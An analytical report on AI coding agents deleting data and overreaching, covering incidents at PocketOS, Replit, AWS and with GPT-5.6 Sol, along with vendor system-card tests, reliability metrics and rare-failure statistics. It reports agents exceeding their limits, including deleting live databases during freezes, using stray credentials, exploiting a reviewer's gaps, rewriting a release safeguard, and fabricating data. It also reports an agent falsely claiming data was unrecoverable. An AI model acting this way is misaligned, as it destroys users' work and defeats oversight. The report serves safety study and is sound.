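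The confession also overstates how clearly the agent's rules forbade the deletion. The rule it quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a program developers use to track versions of their code, and a request to Railway's API isn't a git command. Most people would see that the same caution applies to deleting a database, but the rule covers only git. The agent had also been told never to guess, which is hard to follow to the letter because any action rests on some unchecked assumption.

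### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted a live database even though its user had told it to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system.

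The obstacle here seems to have been a database query that returned no results. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked at the empty results, run commands without authorization and ignored his instruction to wait for approval. This confession needs the same caution as the one at PocketOS. Lemkin could check his own messages to see whether he had told the agent to wait, but the only evidence that it "panicked" is its own statement, which explains its behavior in human terms.

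The freeze, whatever form it took, left the agent able to alter the live database. Crane cites a similar case from December 2025, when a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to stop an agent from making changes until the user approves. In both cases the user thought changes were impossible, but the agent had only been told not to make them.

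Accounts of the damage differ here too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss. *Local Tech Company's AI Agent Panics*, from the news aggregator Briefly, says Replit later restored the database, although the agent had said this was impossible. Briefly is a weak source, but the detail is important if true, because an owner who believes an agent's statement that data is gone may give up on data that still exists, or overwrite it while trying to rebuild.

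The agent also fabricated data, which the OECD entry describes as an attempt to cover up the error. The false data could have hidden the loss from Lemkin. But agents sometimes invent records to fill gaps even when nothing has gone wrong, so the fabrication alone doesn't establish that the agent was trying to hide the error.

### The AWS interruption, December 2025

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. The newspaper's evidence came from four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The incident became public only because employees talked to the newspaper, as Amazon had written an internal report but never published it.

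In the newspaper's account, engineers gave Kiro a problem to fix and let it work without intervening. Kiro then chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. An environment is the set of programs and settings that a service needs to run. Rebuilding one from scratch is a common way to fix an obscure fault and does little harm in a test system, but in production, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes.

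Amazon replied publicly the next day. It said the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that had broader permissions than it should have. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also rejected as "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second AI-related incident had affected AWS. Three employees had told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that an earlier outage involved another Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer.

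The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand, given the same permissions. The Financial Times also quoted Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The agent may well have chosen a drastic repair, and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to carry that repair out. The facts as both sides describe them don't settle which of the two was to blame.

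It is less clear why nobody reviewed the deletion. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which retells the newspaper's story, says that major changes normally needed approval from several people, but that Kiro avoided this because it inherited the engineer's permissions. However, Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, which suggests that any earlier rule did not cover every case.

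The incident was minor by Amazon's standards. In October 2025, a bug in conventional automation software had caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But according to the Financial Times, Kiro chose its procedure itself, whereas conventional automation repeats a procedure that somebody wrote in advance and that engineers can inspect before it runs.

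### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, reported that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer had been using Codex in a mode that gives it a lot of autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent was cleaning up after a task when a sub-agent, a second agent it had launched to review the work, ran a command that would delete Shumer's home folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the command after it had removed most of the files.

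Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the error a few days later in a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The error involved HOME, an environment variable that programs normally use to find the user's home folder, where documents, photographs and settings are kept. In the cases Sottiaux described, the model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

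Many programs write their settings to whatever folder HOME names, so a developer can test a program without disturbing anyone's real settings by pointing HOME to a temporary folder and deleting that folder afterwards. But the change to HOME may not last. If an agent sets HOME in one session and runs the deletion in another, HOME may have returned to its usual value, in which case the command deletes the user's real home folder and everything in it. Sottiaux did not say which mistake occurred in each case.

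Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access mode and were running Codex without its sandbox or its automatic review of risky commands. When OpenAI changed Codex in August, it also removed one way that full access could start unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a brief summary of other outlets' reporting. Some users may therefore have been running Codex without these protections without knowing it.

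Sottiaux's follow-up in August gave the same cause as the July statement, according to a summary in Daily News, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. The agent had reused system variables such as HOME in commands meant for temporary cleanup. OpenAI's remedies included further safety training for the model and closer checks on deletion commands.

That explanation doesn't fit every case that users attributed to the model. On 13 July Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied his production database. He had asked for sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Bruno Lemos*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup step, which removed every record from the users table and any tables linked to it. The address given for the test database in the project's settings led to the live one.

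Developers normally wipe a test database after a test, and they often automate the cleanup. A person who trusted the same setting and ran the same cleanup would also have emptied the table. The agent could have noticed the danger by checking the table's contents before deleting them, but the setting already had the wrong address before the agent began.

Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that three developers described losing data in separate incidents. One said the damage began after the agent had finished its assigned task.

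### Later reports

Similar reports have continued. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup, wiped it while trying to undo an error, and apologized with "Sorry, typo". The incident closely resembles OpenAI's problem with HOME, although a different company trained the model.

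Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from the same month, reports that the directory was deleted during a test of protections against accidental deletion, apparently because two uses of one variable name collided. Shortly beforehand, an automatic safety system had switched the session from the model the developer was using to an older one, Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed.

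Some reports come only from the person affected. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from one project folder. Codex began deleting files across the whole drive, and the student noticed only when error messages appeared about files it lacked permission to remove. By then, about 700 GB was gone. The student accepted part of the blame for having given Codex full access.

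In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on OpenAI's site for reporting faults in Codex, a user called lasertiger claims that an agent running GPT-6 Sol did more than $10,000 of damage when asked to restart a server. Systemd is the program that starts and manages everything else on many Linux machines, and containers are packages in which companies run their services. The complaint suggests that such accidents did not stop with GPT-5.6, but it is one person's account and nobody else has confirmed it.

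### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five cases with the most detail. It separates the agent's error from the conditions that let the error do damage.

| Case | Agent's error | Permission that allowed it | Missing check | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Made an unrequested deletion, probably in the belief that it affected only staging | Token with access to the whole account, left in an unrelated file | API deleted at once, without confirmation or delay | Backups seemed lost; Railway restored the data after about two days |
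| Replit and SaaStr | Made changes despite a freeze | Access to the live database | Nothing enforced the instruction to wait for approval | Agent called the loss irreversible; Replit reportedly restored the data |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Reportedly chose to delete and rebuild a live environment | Engineer's role was broader than intended | Nobody reviewed the action first | 13-hour interruption of one service; no report of lost data |
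| GPT-5.6 Sol (Shumer) | Mistook the home folder for a temporary one | Commands could delete anything in the home folder | Probably no sandbox or automatic review | Most files deleted before Shumer stopped the command |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Lemos) | Ran a test cleanup on the live database | Test settings contained the live database's address | Cleanup did not check which database it was emptying | User records and linked tables emptied |

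The agents' errors fall roughly into two groups. Some agents did something they had been told not to do or that nobody had requested, and others did something reasonable to the wrong object. The PocketOS case belongs in both groups. A clearer instruction might stop an agent from exceeding its task, but it won't help an agent that has misidentified a folder, because that agent's records would show it following the instruction.

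Most of the losses required several conditions at once. At PocketOS, the agent had to attempt a deletion, find a token that worked in production and use an interface that deleted immediately. If any of these had been missing, the database would have survived or Crane could have restored it himself. The loss lasted two days because he could not see the backups that Railway still had. If the same deletion had gone through Railway's website, he would have had until Sunday afternoon to reverse it.

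The home folder deletions required the fewest conditions. On an ordinary computer, a program running under a person's account can usually delete all of that person's files, so these deletions did not depend on a stray token or misconfigured role. With Codex running with full access and without its sandbox or automatic review, one mistaken command was enough to delete the folder.

Many of these conditions had probably existed for weeks or months without causing harm. A token with too much access is harmless while it sits unused in a file, and a test address that leads to the live database is harmless until somebody runs a cleanup. Such conditions make an average failure rate misleading for an individual firm. Suppose an agent attempts a wrongful deletion in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and one firm in 20 has a setup in which that deletion would reach production data. The rate of disasters across all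 firms is 1 in 200,000 tasks, but for a firm with the dangerous setup it is 1 in 10,000, and that firm probably doesn't know it has the setup.

Agents may also find such weaknesses faster than people do. An employee who has worked near a badly placed token for a year has had little reason to try it on a different system. An agent that meets an obstacle may search files for anything that works, and may do this in every session.

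### What the reports can show

The quality of the evidence varies between cases. In the PocketOS case, two parties with opposed interests agree on the central facts. Crane had contacted lawyers and had reason to emphasize Railway's faults, while Railway had a reputation to defend. Yet Railway admitted that its API deleted data without any way to undo it, and Crane announced that he had his data back. These statements deserve extra weight because each went against the interests of the party making it. OpenAI likewise confirmed that its model had deleted users' files. Amazon confirmed the interruption and the excess permissions, but said nothing about what Kiro did.

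The number of articles about an incident is a poor guide to how well established it is. The AI Incident Database lists the same four articles for both the Shumer and Lemos incidents, and those articles rely largely on what the two men posted online. The database's editors signal this uncertainty with words such as "reportedly" and "alleged". They also file close repeats of a known incident as "variants" of it, which keeps the list manageable but means that the number of incidents listed isn't the number of times such failures happened.

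The OECD's monitor labels its summaries as AI-written. Its PocketOS entry describes significant data loss without mentioning the recovery, and it files the company, which makes software for car rental firms, under "real estate". Human reporters also make mistakes, as in one sentence of Leib's article that describes Cursor as Railway's product. These databases are useful for finding cases, but anyone who wants to know what an agent did has to go back to the people involved and, where possible, to the record of its commands. A user's memory or an agent's apology can't replace that record, which would show the exact command, the folder or database it targeted, and whether anyone approved it.

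Press reports also favor dramatic accidents. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and Shumer's about 4.5 million, partly because a nine-second deletion followed by a confession makes a good story. A firm that loses an afternoon's work and restores it from a backup has no reason to tell anyone, and a large company may have good reasons to keep an incident private. Amazon's would probably not have become public if employees had not spoken to the Financial Times. But people who delete the wrong database by hand seldom make international news, so the coverage may make agents seem worse than the people they replace.

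The most important figure missing from the reports is the number of tasks in which a deletion could have happened. OpenAI said it had investigated "a handful" of deletions and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, that they were extremely rare, but the failure rate can't be calculated without that number. Suppose there were five deletions. If users had by then given Codex 100,000 tasks with full access and no sandbox, the rate would be 1 in 20,000 tasks. With 10 million such tasks, it would be 1 in 2 million. If only one affected user in ten complained, both rates would be ten times higher. An owner deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would make very different choices at the two ends of that range, and the published accounts are consistent with either.

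## Why capable agents still take destructive actions

Accident reports seldom record how many tasks an agent had attempted or what the model wrote before it acted, but developers can learn both from their own tests. OpenAI publishes some of its test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. In these tests, agents deleted or overwrote the wrong things for several reasons, only one of which was a lack of skill.

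### Slips, wrong assumptions, silence and persistence

An agent can have a sound plan and still issue the wrong command. In July 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' home folders, apparently while trying to delete temporary folders it had created. Such slips are much like typing errors. Better models probably make fewer of them, but an agent may issue hundreds of commands in a single task, and a slip that is harmless in a command that lists files can be disastrous in one that deletes them.

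An agent can also run the right command on the wrong system. The model's only information about the system is the text in its input, which may not show which system the command will affect. At PocketOS, the ID in the deletion request did not show whether the volume belonged to staging or production, and the agent apparently guessed instead of checking. Many such guesses are right, so an agent can keep guessing for a long time before one does harm.

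A model may also act carelessly because it mistakes a real system for a toy environment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested GPT-6 Astra, notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their assigned task.

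Instructions are always incomplete, so an agent has to interpret what the user left out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), misbehavior by coding agents generally comes from a mix of overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively, with the agent treating every action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean a folder but doesn't mention the half-finished notes in it, because no sensible colleague would throw them away. An agent that assumes it may do anything the user hasn't forbidden might delete them.

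Agents can also go ahead when the user hasn't replied at all. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. The agent often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, it had recognized in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

Other failures begin when something blocks the agent, such as a missing password or a refused request. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the work running, but a job could not read its files in the cloud. The agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorized it to find or move credentials. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to pursue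 a user's goal further than the user intended.

Developers can't simply train this persistence away, because an agent that gave up at the first error would finish very little. It is sensible to try another source when a download fails, but not to try another way in when a permission system refuses a request, because somebody set up the system to refuse it. Both errors may appear as a line or two of text, and the model has to work out which kind it is dealing with.

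OpenAI's account of these causes comes largely from a monitor, a second AI model that reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works. This is better evidence than the confession at PocketOS, because the agent wrote the reasoning before it acted. But a monitor can more easily detect an agent that decides to get around a refusal, since it may write out its plan, than one that confuses two databases and so writes nothing suspicious. Slips and wrong assumptions may therefore be more common than OpenAI's account suggests.

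### What a written prohibition can do

A user who worries about such accidents may add an instruction like "never delete anything". Developers train language models to follow instructions, so this makes a deletion command less likely, but not impossible. The model picks each small piece of its output according to probabilities computed from all the text in its input. That text also includes the user's goal, the latest error message and the results of earlier commands, some of which may favor a deletion.

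If the model produces a prohibited command, the surrounding program runs it unless someone has added a check for prohibited commands. If the agent's credential lacks permission to delete, however, the database blocks deletions whatever the model writes.

Some of OpenAI's tests indicate that a written rule can reduce destructive actions. OpenAI ran each model in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software, and compared the results with and without a confirmation policy, a text that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and easily confused items to invite mistakes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the overall rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to 0.0%.

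AISI found an even larger effect in its cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This small change in wording reduced the rate about thirtyfold, to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that attempted 1,000 such tasks would still have a 98% chance of taking such an action at least once.

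The wording of instructions can also increase the risk. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more when its instructions emphasized persistence. If a user writes "never delete anything" and then "don't stop until it works," the two instructions may conflict, and the user cannot be sure which one the model will follow.

### Training an agent to leave its user's edits alone

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the finished code works, destroying someone else's work along the way doesn't reduce it.

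OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes a user had made during the task. Suppose an agent edits a file and the user then corrects a paragraph in it. The agent sees that the file differs from what it wrote, treats the difference as a fault and restores its own version. The user loses the correction unless they saved it elsewhere.

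OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a remedy. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI had already used the training method for two models in the previous few months, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

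To check if the training worked, OpenAI tested whether an agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) later introduced a harder test, in which an agent that has worked for a long time must undo its own changes and leave the simulated user's work intact. The table combines scores from these tests with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card*. A perfect score is 1.

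| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: own changes perfectly undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 in the GPT-5.6 card) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
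| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | – | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the original test but worse on the harder one, where it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. Apparently, training the model not to revert a user's edits did not teach it to tell those edits from its own when it had to undo something. OpenAI then trained its agents on that kind of task too, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 53%. The models differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training.

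OpenAI's test places user changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them, which makes failures far more frequent than in normal work, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol destroys data in 17% of ordinary tasks. The score also doesn't measure how much the agent destroyed. It covers a user's edits and data inside the task's workspace, so a model could do well and still delete a home folder or a live database. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the day it released the model, and the reports of deleted home folders began the next day.

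An agent that did nothing would pass a test that only checks whether it avoids destructive actions. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI therefore gives a second score that counts a task only if the agent also completed it correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. In 39% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the user's data but did not complete the task correctly.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary instructions, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them and more independently. Some of the decline may therefore come from the missing instructions. Some may also be chance, since OpenAI gives no sample sizes with the scores.

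### How often agents overreach in everyday coding

The destructive-action test measures behavior in situations that OpenAI designed to cause trouble. To estimate how a new model will behave in more ordinary work, OpenAI replays its staff's past coding tasks and has the model take the final turn, with simulated tools. A monitor then grades any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior "that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not observed any level 4 behavior from GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

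OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rate was low. It saw a similar increase when its staff began using the model. OpenAI suspects this was partly due to the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use heavily.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When the agent did not find their names in the one place it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and it acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines may have been lost.

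In this example, the agent should have asked about the missing names, but it continued. It also applied a permission to machines the user had never mentioned. A rule against deleting anything without authorization might not have helped, because the user had authorized a deletion and the agent seems to have treated that as enough.

For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol:

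| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at level 3 or above in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Destructive action in a simulated workplace, without the confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Pressed on after a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |

In the first row, the monitor flagged 73 of 54,218 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. If a firm gave an agent 1,000 tasks and these rates held, the chance of at least one such flag would be 74% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% with GPT-6 Astra. Many of these flags would not involve deletion, since level 3 also covers acts such as uploading private data to an unapproved service.

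The last two rows cover tests of persistence, with both models at their maximum reasoning effort. In the reviewer test, a second model has just rejected a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it usually retried much the same command, but in 0.3% of attempts it exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup. In the warning test, the obstacle comes from the simulated workplace itself. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and other safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. OpenAI built both tests after finishing training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have trained on them.

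OpenAI credits the improvement to changes throughout training, from the mix of initial data to the grading during reinforcement learning. But the flag counts are harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That answers part of the concern, but it doesn't rule out suspicions the model never voiced.

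GPT-6 Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which is part of what the monitor reads, so a model could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. This problem matters less for deletions than for deception, because OpenAI's evaluations suggest that highly destructive actions are usually recognizable from the commands alone.

GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in at least one respect. The monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials. Such a search is how the agent at PocketOS got a token that could delete a production database. Several of OpenAI's examples show the same persistence as before. One user asked GPT-6 Astra to release emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so the agent rewrote the release program to make an exception and tried again. In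 another task, it was asked to add fake users to a staging system. When its attempt was refused, it tried to write them directly into the database.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

OpenAI's tests compare its own models on particular kinds of misbehavior. Rabanser and colleagues asked more broadly whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They divided reliability into four dimensions that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics to measure them.

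| Dimension | What it concerns | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task | Success or failure; types of action; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changes that shouldn't matter | Faults in its tools; new data formats or tool interfaces; rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
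| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

The predictability metrics include calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell from those scores which results to check. The Brier score reflects both properties and is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome.

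For consistency of success, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and call the share of successes p̂ (pronounced "p-hat"). The task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula compares how much the results vary with how much they could vary. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p̂(1 − p̂), which is at most 0.25, when success and failure are equally common. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives (2p̂ − 1)².

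If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, p̂ is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. With three successes, the score falls to 0.04. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the agent is perfectly consistent in both cases.

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three of five runs on every task and has a consistency of 0.04. The first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails on and keep them away from it. The second agent's owner learns much less from a successful trial, because the agent may fail the same task next time. This difference matters a lot when a failure can destroy something. An agent that always wipes the wrong folder in a certain situation will do it the first time someone tests that situation on a copy, but one that does it only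 occasionally may pass the test and then wipe the folder in production.

An AI judge reads the full record of each task, lists the rules the agent broke, and counts the worst violation toward the safety score, which combines the probability and severity of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran each model five times on every task, then tested it with reworded requests, altered data formats and deliberately triggered tool failures.

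Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, although Rabanser and colleagues had turned off random sampling in the models that allowed it. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when somebody reworded the request, which is another reason not to rely on the exact phrasing of a prohibition. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

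The safety results were much better. Recent models broke far fewer of the rules in τ-bench, and each company's most capable models had the best records. Most violations were minor or moderate. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violations across all the models.

These findings are compatible because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety. Its small rise over 24 months therefore doesn't mean that agents became only slightly less dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues prefer to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in it.

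Rabanser and colleagues' safety data can't show how often an agent causes a catastrophe. With 26 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard runs give a model only 130 chances to break a rule, far too few to detect a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks. The AI judge can also make mistakes. They ran each benchmark with only one surrounding program, and a different one might change the results.

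### Whether enough capability makes agents reliable

One could object that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable. An agent that succeeds at everything is perfectly consistent, and it is well calibrated if it always reports full confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because the models they tested were far from perfect on realistic tasks and they expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to an owner, since one may fail on a known set of tasks and the other unpredictably. An agent may also do well on a benchmark and then fail when small details change.

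The newest OpenAI model in their study was GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, and models have continued to become more capable. But their reply doesn't depend on how accurate any particular model is. An agent that succeeds on 99.99% of tasks is nearly perfect by benchmark standards, but its owner would still need to know whether it failed the rest by stopping harmlessly or by deleting databases.

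Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but that smaller models were often just as consistent or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. This variety is useful for generating ideas, but when an agent maintains a database, a successful trial may not have tested the commands it will run next time.

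OpenAI's results don't show a simple relationship between capability and safety either. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the larger models were better at preserving a user's edits, with scores of 0.83 for Sol, 0.81 for Terra and 0.73 for the small, fast Luna. But in the simulated workplaces without the confirmation policy, Terra did best, with unwanted outcomes in 13.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for Sol and 19.7% for Luna. Level 3 actions became more frequent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then less frequent with GPT-6 Astra, even though each model was more capable than the one before.

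Greater capability may reduce some causes of destructive actions and worsen others, which would explain this pattern. A more capable model should make fewer slips and be better at identifying which system it is using. But it can also find more ways around an obstacle, so it may do more damage by pressing on if training rewarded it mainly for finishing the job. Whether it stops to ask depends largely on what its developers rewarded.

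Owners may also give a better agent more work. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many level 3 flags per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a firm that switched from Sol to Astra and doubled the number of tasks would face almost the same chance of at least one such flag as before.

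## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI could compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra because both models misbehaved often enough for a monitor to count the cases. The failures an owner fears most are much rarer, and a test of ordinary size will usually contain none of them. The owner then has to decide how much to infer about the risk from a test with no failures.

### What a clean test proves

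Suppose an agent completes n test tasks without destroying anything. Its failure rate may still be above zero, and the test can only limit how high it is. If the rate per task is p and failures are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides, and replacing log(1 − p) with −p as before, gives −pn ≈ −3, so

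p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI system completes n test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. After 300 tasks without a failure, the bound is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million tasks with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

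Published tests are much smaller than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety study that found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. Even if OpenAI's monitor had flagged none of the 54,218 coding tasks that GPT-6 Astra replayed, the upper bound would still have been about 1 in 18,000.

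The rule also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the agent's future work. Running the same 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each produces three million runs but little evidence about any other task. The agent must also stay the same throughout. At 1,000 tasks a day, three million tasks take more than eight years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

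### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft control software long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm the low failure rates required of such software. For a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

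Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of testing several separately written programs to a modest standard and multiplying their failure rates. Confirming that the programs fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

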